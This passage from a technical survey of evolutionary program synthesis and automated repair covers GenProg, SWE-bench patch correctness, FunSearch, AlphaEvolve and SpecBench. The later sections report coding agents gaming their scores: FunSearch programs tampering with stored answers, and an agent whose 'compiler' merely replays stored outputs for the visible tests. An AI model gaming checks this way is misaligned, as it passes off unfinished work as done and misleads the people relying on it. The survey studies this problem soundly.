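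The specification also supplies a graded score. Each broken requirement adds a penalty that depends on how far the output is from meeting it. An unmet "at least" costs the shortfall plus a constant, which is 1 in this example. For "equals *a* or *b*", only the smaller penalty counts. Suppose a program for the larger of two numbers receives 3 and 8:

| Output | At least 3 | At least 8 | Equals 3 or 8 | Total penalty |
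|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program's fitness depends mainly on its total penalty over all the tests, and a test's fitness is the total penalty of all the programs on that test. Every five generations, the system also pauses the programs' evolution and evolves the tests against the best program for 1,024 generations.

Arcuri compared three sources of tests: random sampling, co-evolution, and co-evolution with separate groups of tests, each meant to break a different requirement. Each run had 5,000 programs and 200 generations. In the table, the first number is how many of 100 runs produced a correct program, and the second is how many ended with a wrong program that passed all its final tests.

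| Task | Random tests | Co-evolved tests | Co-evolved in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest value in a list | 8 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 15 / 0 |
| Check whether all values are equal | 0 / 34 | 3 / 78 | 3 / 71 |
| Classify a triangle | 0 / 0 | 0 / 72 | 13 / 36 |
| Swap two values in a list | 0 / 85 | 12 / 1 | 18 / 0 |
| Put two values in order, given a swap routine | 0 / 94 | 18 / 66 | 91 / 7 |
| Sort a list, given the ordering routine | 97 / 2 | 97 / 1 | 86 / 6 |

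Random tests did very badly on the swapping task, probably because most of them were invalid. A valid test needs two positions that exist in the list. The lists had at most 16 values, but the random positions ranged from −128 to 127, so at most one test in 256 was valid. Programs pass invalid tests automatically, because the specification doesn't restrict the output for invalid inputs. Evolution could find the rare valid inputs.

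Co-evolved tests also miss faults. When the task was to check whether all values are equal, most runs ended with a wrong program that the tests had not exposed. Such faults can be hard to trigger. For example, a program that compares only the first and last values gives a wrong answer only when those two match and another value differs.

The programs were small, and without the extra routines no run produced a program that could put two values in order, sort a list or find a median. Arcuri blames the scoring for much of this. A program that does nothing to a list keeps all its values, and a program that fills the list with one constant produces a list that is in order. Each fully meets part of the specification for sorting, but neither contains anything that helps meet the rest.

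In one case, it helped to run the search several times and take the majority answer from the resulting programs. Of the triangle programs that passed their final tests, 27% were correct, but the majority answer from groups of seven was right on every input in 54 of 100 trials, because different programs tended to fail on different inputs.

How much work the user has to do is harder to judge. Arcuri and Yao wrote in 2007 that a formal specification is usually easier to write than the code. Two years later Arcuri wrote that it might be harder, and that this might be why few companies use formal specifications. The later view seems right for a median, because anyone with a sorting routine can sort the values and take the middle one, while Arcuri's specification has to count how many values lie on each side of the answer.

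Some recent systems drop the formal specification and have a language model write both the programs and the tests from a description in English, so the tests can be wrong too. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) reports that one such system, which treated its generated tests as correct, solved 52.1% of 80 programming problems, while the same model solved 57.5% when it wrote an answer directly. Silva and Perera think faulty tests caused the system to damage correct programs.

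Their own system gives every program and every test a probability of being correct, starting at 20%. A pass or a failure counts for more when the test is more likely to be correct. With their settings, and ignoring a factor that slows the updates, passing a new test multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 1.2, and failing it hardly changes them. Once a test's probability reaches 90%, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.4 and a failure divides them by about nine. The system treats the one to three examples that come with each problem as certainly correct, so if a program fails one, its probability falls to zero.

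On the 37 hardest problems, the model alone solved 26.1%. Evolving its programs on the given examples raised that to 41.4%, which was most of the total gain. Adding a fixed set of generated tests raised it to 44.1%, and evolving the tests raised it to 49.6%. The last two results varied by 5 to 8 percentage points between runs, so the benefit of evolving the tests is plausible but not well established.

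*CoCoEvo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also evolves programs and tests together. It favours tests that good programs pass and tests that about half of the programs pass, since a test that every program passes can't separate correct programs from incorrect ones. A mistaken test can also split the programs in half, so *CoCoEvo* discards tests whose pass rate among the better programs is below average. If the programs and tests share a misreading of the description, neither system can detect it unless one of the given examples contradicts it.

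### Comparing a program's outputs with each other

In metamorphic testing, the user states a relation that must hold between the outputs for two related inputs, and the computer checks it on any number of random inputs. This requires neither a formal specification nor the right answers for the extra tests. For Smallest, reordering the four numbers must not change the result. The faulty program `min(a, min(c, d))` returns 7 for 9, 1, 7 and 8, but returns 1 when the first two numbers are swapped, so at least one of those answers must be wrong.

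A relation alone is a weak requirement. A program that returns the largest number also passes the reordering test, as does one that always returns 0. In *MTGP*, Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023) therefore combined metamorphic tests with ordinary labelled cases. Lexicase selection makes this easy because it considers one test at a time and can treat both kinds alike.

They used grammar-guided GP on three benchmark problems, with two relations for each. In Grade, a higher score must never get a worse grade. In Small or Large, a higher number must never move the answer back towards "small". In Count Odds, the program counts the odd numbers in a list. Adding copies of 2, 4 and 6 to the list must leave the count unchanged, and adding copies of 1, 3 and 5 must raise it.

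Standard GP had 25, 50 or 100 labelled cases, and the combined method had the same number plus enough metamorphic tests to make 200. Each entry shows how many of 100 runs produced a program that was right on 1,000 held-out cases, out of those that passed all their training tests:

| Problem | Labelled cases | Labelled cases only | With metamorphic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 25 | 28 of 43 (65%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |
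| Count Odds | 50 | 46 of 59 (78%) | 35 of 43 (81%) |
| Count Odds | 100 | 64 of 70 (91%) | 59 of 61 (97%) |
| Grade | 25 | 4 of 83 (5%) | 14 of 74 (19%) |
| Grade | 50 | 12 of 86 (14%) | 15 of 76 (20%) |
| Grade | 100 | 23 of 81 (28%) | 33 of 84 (39%) |
| Small or Large | 25 | 2 of 94 (2%) | 7 of 58 (12%) |
| Small or Large | 50 | 11 of 79 (14%) | 25 of 77 (32%) |
| Small or Large | 100 | 35 of 91 (38%) | 29 of 86 (34%) |

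The share of passing programs that generalised rose in seven of the nine comparisons. Sobania and colleagues reasonably consider this share more important than the number of successes, because a user can repeat a failed run but can't easily recognise a wrong program that passes. Even the improved shares are low for two of the problems. With 25 labelled cases, about seven in eight of the programs that passed on the Small or Large problem were still wrong.

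In eight of the nine settings, doubling the labelled cases produced a higher share than adding the metamorphic tests. Even with all 200 labelled cases available, adding 800 metamorphic tests raised the share from 48% to 62% for both Grade and Small or Large, and from 98% to 100% for Count Odds.

The relations themselves probably limited the gains. A program that puts the cut-off for "small" at 1,004 instead of 1,000 never breaks the rule about higher numbers. A program that counts only 1s, 3s and 5s satisfies both rules for Count Odds but misses every 7. A user could choose better relations, but would need to anticipate the mistakes. The programs were ordinary benchmark functions, so the method's value for larger software is unknown.

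### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something the user wanted. Arcuri's specification for the median doesn't require the program to leave the input list unchanged. A program could rearrange the list, return the right median and be provably correct, while breaking other code that relied on the original order. Arcuri knew this and left the requirement out because it would have made the task much harder.

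The risk grows if the same system writes both the program and the specification. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to evolve short C functions together with formal statements of what they do, including loop invariants. A program scores one point if the checker Frama-C accepts it and another if Frama-C proves that the code satisfies those statements. The best configuration produced verified code for about 90% of the tasks, compared with 85% for the strongest alternative.

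The score doesn't measure whether the statements match the original request. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the model writes only that the result must be at least as large as every item. A function that always returns the largest integer the computer can store would get a full score. Luo and colleagues do prompt the model to check its work against the request, and the specification they print for this task correctly also requires the result to be in the list. But a person would have to read each specification to be sure it matches the request.

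In *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, Samplawski and Cobb (2026) give a real example of a proof that leaves important questions unanswered. Their system evolved code to convert readings from a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, into a standard format for medical records. A language model wrote the variations, and a theorem prover scored each one 1 or 0. All ten runs found a program that the prover accepted, taking about ten minutes and 18 cents of model use on average.

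The theorem is that every valid reading produces a record in the required format. The proved program that Samplawski and Cobb print does this, but it dates every record to midnight on 1 January 1970 and assigns it to a placeholder patient called "example". The format requires a time and a patient, and the oximeter's data contains neither, so no program could fill them in correctly from that input. The program also ignores the device's indicators of whether the reading is valid and whether a finger is present. It copies the oxygen value unchanged, so a value of 127 would be recorded as an oxygen saturation of 127%, even though it lies outside the normal range of 88 to 100 and is presumably the device's code for a missing reading.

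All ten runs produced essentially the same program, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. A better specification could require the converter to reject invalid readings and to receive the time and the patient's identity from elsewhere, but someone who understands how the records will be used has to add those requirements.

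## Evolving changes to existing software

Researchers have also used GP on real software, to search for small changes to programs that people have already written instead of writing new ones from scratch. They call this approach genetic improvement and have used it to fix bugs and make programs faster. A useful change may be no longer than a benchmark solution, even if the program has a million lines.

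### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg is the best-known system of this kind. It needs the source code of a C program and a set of tests. Most of the tests pass and record behaviour that the repair must keep. At least one fails, which shows the bug. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe the search:

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1. One that both failing and passing tests execute gets 0.1, and one that no test executes gets 0.
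2. It creates 40 random patches, each with a single edit. To make an edit, it picks a statement according to the weights, then deletes it, inserts a copy of another statement in front of it, or replaces it with such a copy.
3. It applies each patch to the program and runs the failing tests and a random sample of the passing ones. Fitness is the number of tests passed, with the originally failing tests counting double.
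4. It chooses parents by tournament. Crossover joins the edits of two parents into one list and drops each edit with a probability of one half. Every patch then gets another mutation.
5. Patches with the best possible score on the sample have to pass the whole test suite. The search ends when one does, or after ten generations or 12 hours.

An earlier version of GenProg could also swap two statements, but swaps were up to ten times less successful than the other edits. That version stored a complete syntax tree for every candidate. GenProg now stores only the edits, because a population of trees would not have fitted in memory for at least 36 of the 105 defects in the later experiments.

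GenProg inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place has probably got it right in another. A copied statement may use only variables that exist in its new location. In earlier experiments without this rule, 32% of the variants failed to compile, and with it fewer than 10% did. The idea that existing code can supply the material for a fix is known as the plastic surgery hypothesis, and *Dynamic Analysis can be Improved with Automatic Test Suite Refactoring* (2015) cites research that supports it.

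Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs, including PHP and Python, with 5.1 million lines of code between them. It found patches that passed the tests for 55 defects. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average and cost $7.32 in rented computing time.

### Plausible patches and correct ones

A patch is plausible if it makes all the available tests pass, and correct if it fixes the fault without breaking anything else. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the 414 patches GenProg had produced for the 55 defects. Only 110 were plausible. The other 304 gave a wrong output on at least one of the tests GenProg had used to accept them.

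The mistake was in the scripts that ran the tests. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and ignored its output. PHP's test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched PHP. A patch that crashed PHP could therefore crash the script, and GenProg counted some of these crashes as passes.

Five of the 110 plausible patches were correct, and those five fixed two of the 105 defects. Nearly all the plausible patches (104) had the same effect as a single deletion, or as making the program return or exit early.

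Deleting code is an easy way to pass a thin test suite. Suppose the seat-booking component should refuse orders for more than ten seats but mistakenly also refuses orders for exactly ten. The failing test checks that an order for ten seats succeeds. If no test tries to order eleven, GenProg can pass every test by deleting the check on order size, but a customer could then book the whole theatre. The right fix changes one comparison sign, which GenProg can't do unless the corrected statement already exists somewhere in the program. Some of GenProg's real patches were just as harmful. One removed a check in libtiff and reopened a security hole that let an attacker run their own code.

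Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return, or deletes a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Kali correctly fixed both defects that GenProg had fixed, so neither repair needed copied code. Le Goues and colleagues had described a PHP repair that adapts code from a neighbouring function, but according to Qi and colleagues, it came from a run where a person had supplied hints.

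Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found none.

This was partly because GenProg often couldn't build the correct patch. A later system called SPR could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could build only three of those. The score also gave GenProg very little guidance. Most defects had a single failing test, so a patch either passed it or scored no better than the original program, as with half-finished solutions to Checksum. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) also says that GenProg can't distinguish between partly correct patches and so has trouble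 composing complex ones. RSRepair, which tries random edits without any evolution, reportedly found patches faster.

### Judging patches on independent tests

Large programs seldom come with a second test suite that could check a patch, so Smith, Barr and colleagues used 998 small, faulty student programs in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* The programs came from IntroClass, which also supplied six of the GP benchmark problems. For each exercise, the instructor wrote one set of tests from the requirements, and a tool generated another to cover every branch of a correct solution. GenProg evolved patches using one set, and the researchers held out the other to check them.

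GenProg patched 466 of 778 faulty programs using the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. Patches were better when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests. RSRepair's patches tended to break more than they fixed in programs that already passed most of their tests.

The origin of the tests mattered even more. Patches evolved on the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches evolved on the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. Because the two groups were evaluated on different held-out tests, part of that gap may be due only to the instructor's tests being harder to pass.

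In one of the exercises, students write a program that returns the median of three numbers. One student's program failed one of the six generated tests, and GenProg found a patch that passed all six. But if the numbers are all different and the second is smaller than the first, the patched program returns the third. For 8, 6 and 2, it returns 2 instead of 6. The patched program passed the generated tests because only one of them has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. On the instructor's seven tests, the student's program passed six and the patched program passed five.

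Two remedies that helped with evolved programs did little for patches. Shortening the patches made no difference, probably because a short patch can still delete code the program needs. Taking a majority vote among several patches for the same bug didn't significantly improve GenProg's results either. The students' final programs were a weak standard of comparison, because they also failed many of the generated tests and did not differ from GenProg's patches by a statistically significant amount.

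### Better tests, better ranking and human review

Le Goues and colleagues had written that developers must inspect GenProg's patches, so one reply to these results is that a plausible patch is only a suggestion. Other researchers have tried to improve these suggestions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies and datasets, many of which test methods for doing so.

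Extra tests are useful only if someone knows the right answers. A tool called UnsatGuided takes the expected answers from the faulty program itself. This reduced damage to working features in 16 of 19 relevant cases. For patches that fixed the bug only partly, it helped in two cases and did harm in two. It can do harm because a recorded answer may be the mistake that needs fixing. Another tool, Opad, looks only for crashes and memory errors, which are almost always wrong whatever the program is for. It rejected 321 of 427 incorrect patches, but it can't create correct ones, and adding it to SPR produced just one more correct repair.

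Ranking candidate patches has done more to increase the number of correct repairs. In the search spaces of SPR and its successor Prophet, plausible but wrong patches outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude, so a tool that stops at the first plausible patch will usually accept a wrong one. Prophet learned from developers' past fixes which patches are more likely to be correct, and it tries those first. Qi and colleagues report that it correctly repaired 14 of the 105 defects, seven times as many as GenProg. This is the best evidence that repair tools need information about what programmers want beyond what the tests provide.

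Filters can also work without learning. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) compares how a program runs before and after a patch. A correct patch should change how the failing test runs but have little effect on how the passing tests run. On 139 patches, this method removed 56.3% of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones. But as Wu and colleagues note, the same rule rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches, and several filters did worse on a later collection of 1,988 patches.

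Human reviewers often disagree about whether a patch is correct. When 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch, all five agreed on only 118. The majority verdict usually matched the labels researchers had given the patches earlier, so a panel is fairly reliable, but few projects can assign five reviewers to each bug.

### Making working programs faster

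Speeding up a program that already works avoids the shortage of correct outputs to test against, because the original program can serve as the test oracle. The computer runs the old and new versions on as many inputs as time allows and compares their outputs. Running time is also a better score than a single failing test because it can decrease gradually.

In 2015 Langdon and Mark Harman reported that genetic improvement had made Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program for matching DNA sequences, an average of 70 times faster on the kind of DNA data they targeted, with no loss of quality. The same year, Bobby Bruce, Justyna Petke and Harman cut the energy use of MiniSAT, a program that solves logic problems, by up to 25% for specific applications. Specialisation like this is a legitimate way to save time and energy, since a user who handles only one kind of data doesn't need code meant for others.

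It also carries the risk seen in GenProg's deletions. A check for invalid input takes time, and if all the comparison inputs are valid, removing it makes the program faster without changing any of the outputs compared. Comparing with the original program would expose the missing check only if someone tried an invalid input. Any bug in the original also counts as correct behaviour.

Some companies have used these methods in live systems. In 2017 Saemundur Haraldsson and colleagues described a rehabilitation centre's scheduling software, which repaired itself each day after the last user logged out. It turned the day's recorded errors into tests and evolved patches for them. It fixed 22 bugs in six months. Facebook's SapFix, which combined mutation with ready-made repair templates, proposed fixes for products with tens of millions of lines of code, and engineers reviewed them before release.

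### Patches written by language models

Most current repair systems use a language model to write the patch. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues in open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads the issue and the code and writes a patch, and hidden tests decide whether it counts as a solution. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) warns that findings about older repair tools may not apply here, because GenProg could see the tests that judged it and these agents can't. Plausible but wrong patches are indeed much rarer, but they haven't disappeared:

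| Patches | Passed the tests | Later judged wrong | Share | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 105 | 95% | Analysis by hand, and a new test to expose each fault |
| Three language-model systems | 877 | 68 | 8% | All of the projects' own tests, not just the selected ones |
| The 30 best agents on the leaderboard | 11,041 | 2,184 | 20% | Strengthened tests |

The 8% is probably too low. Researchers ran the same 877 patches and the developers' own fixes on generated inputs, and 260 of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. A difference isn't always an error, though. Of 77 such patches that the researchers examined by hand, 22 were wrong, four were correct, and they could not tell whether the other 51 were correct.

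*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 20% figure. The researchers had a language model write tests for code that the original tests missed. The model also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. One issue in the web framework Django involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert numeric passwords to text. With the stronger tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

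Some of those rejections are unfair. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 60 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected and judged eight correct. Most of the eight had failed only because a test required a detail of the official fix, such as the name of a helper function. They also found three wrong patches among 30 that had passed, which brought the total of wrong patches to 55. For 32 of these, a language model judged that the issue might not require what the failing test checks. The true error rate for these agents may therefore be well below 20%.

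The test machinery still causes its own mistakes, as it did for GenProg. *UTBoost* (2025) corrected the code that reads SWE-bench's test logs and added new tests. It found 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passing, and about a quarter of the leaderboard positions changed.

Asking a second model to review the patch helps only partly. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review the 90 patches and let them run the code. The models accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% to 51% at high effort. They rarely rejected correct patches.

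Agents also can't rely on tests they write themselves. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks such tests against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best system wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the official fix for 59% of tasks. For only 9% of tasks, its tests also accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every incorrect one. In another experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its patches using generated tests. The share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose from 22% to 25%, although the number that passed both sets of tests also rose, from 179 to 187.

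### From patches to components

The 5.1 million lines in GenProg's experiments are a poor measure of what evolution achieved, because people wrote almost all of them. GenProg tried roughly 4,000 patches for each defect, far fewer than the 300,000 programs in a PushGP run, and the patches it found were usually equivalent to a single deletion. It was less likely to succeed when the developers' fix changed many files. Repair tools of that generation also did worse on bugs whose fixes needed new loops, new function calls or a change to an interface, which are what a new component is made of.

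Small edits show that random variation can be useful inside a large program, provided that the tests narrow down where to look and most of the code stays the same. A long series of such edits could in principle produce a new component, but none of these experiments attempted that. Each edit would have to raise the score or leave it unchanged, and a half-built component usually passes none of its tests. Language models make the larger edits. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the required changes average 107 lines across four files, and by early 2026 the best agent was passing the tests on 46% of the tasks.

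## When a language model writes the variations

Since 2022, researchers have replaced GP's random edits with edits that a language model writes, while keeping the rest of the loop much the same. The model makes program size much less of an obstacle. It doesn't make the score a better measure of what the user wants, and some of these searches have produced programs that score well without doing the task.

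### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, the DeepMind system whose programs tampered with their stored answers, evolves one short function inside a fixed program. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points, each with *n* coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie in a line. The aim is to find the largest one for a given *n*. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

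A person wrote most of the program. It gives every point a priority, then repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. Only the function that computes the priority evolves, and the score is the size of the resulting set. Each new version comes about as follows:

1. The system picks two programs from the population, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
2. It shows both to the language model, with the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, followed by the heading of an empty version 2.
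3. The model writes version 2.
4. The computer runs it, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise adds it to the population with its score.

After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a function that produces a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known.

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can change a whole file of code. The user marks the parts that may change and supplies a function that scores the result. Each prompt contains the current program, some earlier ones, their scores and any background the user adds. The model replies with edits, each giving an exact piece of the current code and its replacement. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system evolves up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, while FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines and used millions.

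AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own systems, and Google Cloud reports that one evolved scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

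Most of these results improve something that already worked. In its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud asks users for starting code that is already functionally correct. Novikov and colleagues require a complete starting program, but its functions can just return constants. AlphaEvolve is therefore closer to the genetic improvement of existing software than to Spector's aim of evolving arbitrary software from nothing.

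### Why the model's changes are more useful

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared the two kinds of mutation on a small repair task. They took a Python function that adds up four bits and returns the remainder after division by 2, which is the parity problem again, and introduced up to five bugs. The first four each misspelled a variable, such as `c1` for `b1`, and the fifth changed the 2 to a 3. A single mutation had to fix all the bugs.

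Random mutation became exponentially less successful with each added bug, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. If a random change has a 1 in 50 chance of fixing any one bug, for example, it has about a 1 in 300 million chance of fixing five at once. Lehman and colleagues also tried a small language model trained on changes programmers made to code on GitHub. It could fix all five bugs in one step. Its success rate hardly fell as the misspellings accumulated, but it dropped with the fifth bug, which was a different kind of error.

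Fixing one bug at a time would also have been hard. A parity function that ignores one of its four bits is right only half the time, no better than guessing, so selection is unlikely to keep a partial repair. The model could make the changes together because they follow a pattern. It could also use a comment in the code that explained the function's purpose, which random mutation can't do. But parity is a very common exercise, so the model had probably seen many correct versions.

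The same advantage helps on tasks like Checksum, where a program scores almost nothing until every step is in place. A model that has read the task description can write all the steps at once. The description matters a great deal here, since GPT-4o did no better than PushGP when both had only examples.

Model-written edits also do less damage. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023), which edited Java programs, 292 and 230 edits from the two more detailed prompts passed all the unit tests, compared with 166 and 91 from two standard kinds of random edit. *ELMER* (2026) evolved trading programs and counted a change as catastrophic if the program still ran but performed far worse on new data. This happened with 9% of changes that began as English instructions and 14% of random changes to the syntax tree. The size of an edit also predicted the size of its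 effect much better for the English instructions (a correlation of 0.88, against 0.44 for the random changes), so a search that uses them can usually get a small effect by making a small edit.

If the model's code is invalid, the system can send it back with the reason. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) allowed up to five such retries before turning to a second model. In its experiments, the two models together always produced a valid program in the end.

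One drawback is that a model tends to repeat itself. In the Java experiment, the random edits included over 50% more distinct patches than the model's edits from one of the two better prompts. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that improved on AlphaEvolve's result for packing circles into a square, deals with this by rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones.

### How much evolution adds

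If the model can already write good programs, asking it many times and keeping the best answer (simple sampling) might work as well as evolving a population. Researchers usually test this by letting both methods produce the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that this is unfair to simple sampling, because evolution uses more tokens per program. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary prompt includes the current program and some earlier ones, so each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a program written from the task description alone.

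They ran each of three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 programs per run, and drew 8,000 independent samples per task. They also removed programs that had exploited the scoring. The table shows how far the best evolved score exceeded the best sampled score when evolution and sampling used the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
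|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn: spread points out inside a triangle | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | – |
| Cloudcast: send data to many places cheaply | −1 to 5% | – | 53 to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | – | 15 to 25% |
| PRISM: schedule work for language models | 0% | – | 6 to 15% |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. That is good evidence that sampling can often come close, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by more than 5% in all nine combinations. When the samples ran out, evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off, so a larger sample budget would probably have favoured evolution.

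A small percentage can matter too. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports results for packing 26 circles into a square, scored by the sum of the circles' radii. The best human result is 2.634 and AlphaEvolve's is 2.6358. The improvement is less than 0.1%, so a method that fell 4% short would be far from a record.

Comparisons between evolutionary systems are even less reliable, because most researchers run each one only a few times. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a method called EvoX came last of three on the Cloudcast problem when each method had one run, and first when each had 40. The best way to divide a budget into runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on the PRISM problem, EvoX did best with four long runs, and another method, OpenEvolve, with 36 short ones. *CodeEvolve*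 (2025) reports that its system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets, but that ranking might not hold for a different budget.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 steps each from four systems. The best program was a median of six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems. The most common edits adjusted numbers. Edits that used an outside library, made the code faster or changed the overall algorithm were more likely to raise the score, but they were much rarer. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

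Much of the late progress on the mathematical tasks was tuning that a standard optimisation method could have done with less computation. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and used such a method to adjust the numbers in them, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases the result was at least as good as the best program from the whole run.

Ishibashi and colleagues found that putting more effort into each program can work better than producing more programs. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent that can run its program, read the errors and fix them before submitting it. In systems like this, the model makes more of the corrections that GP leaves to selection. With GPT-5.2-Codex and 40 million tokens, Vesper produced 452 programs and reached a circle-packing score of 2.636. OpenEvolve, with the same model and budget, produced 1,510 programs and reached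 2.541. There were only two runs of each, but the gap is large for this problem.

### Whole systems that pass the visible tests

The better searches still overfit. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs on the contests' private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, but ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

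*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap on much larger programs. Coding agents had to build 30 systems, whose reference versions ranged from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the data format JSON to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. Each agent received a description in English, some starter code and a set of visible tests, and revised its program over many steps. The agents didn't use crossover, but two of the three search methods kept the version with the best score on the visible tests, much as GP does.

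The visible tests check one feature at a time. For an SQL database, one test selects rows, another joins two tables and a third groups rows. The hidden tests combine features, for example in a query that joins two tables, groups the result and then filters the groups. The description requires such combinations to work, and the reference program for each task passes all the tests. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

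Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of about 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden scores, whichever search method Zhao and colleagues used. More capable models had smaller gaps, but all had one. The models were from early 2026 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

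The gap was wider for larger systems. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length is only a rough predictor, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

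Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. Sparser testing of the long programs probably contributes too. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average, about one per 100 lines of code, and the long ones have 54, about one per 850 lines. The trend might be weaker in a benchmark where the number of visible tests grew with program size.

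Four of the programs show how different the failures can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |
| Real C compiler from earlier in the same run, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler, 186,000 lines | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The first is a lookup table, like the one for the days in February. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs. Its own "compiler" recognises each test program and produces code that prints the stored output. The search already had a real compiler that passed 43% of the hidden tests, but the search selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

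The SQL database has the seat-booking problem on a larger scale. The code for each feature works by itself, but the parts don't share information about tables and columns, so the code that groups rows can't find a column that came from a join.

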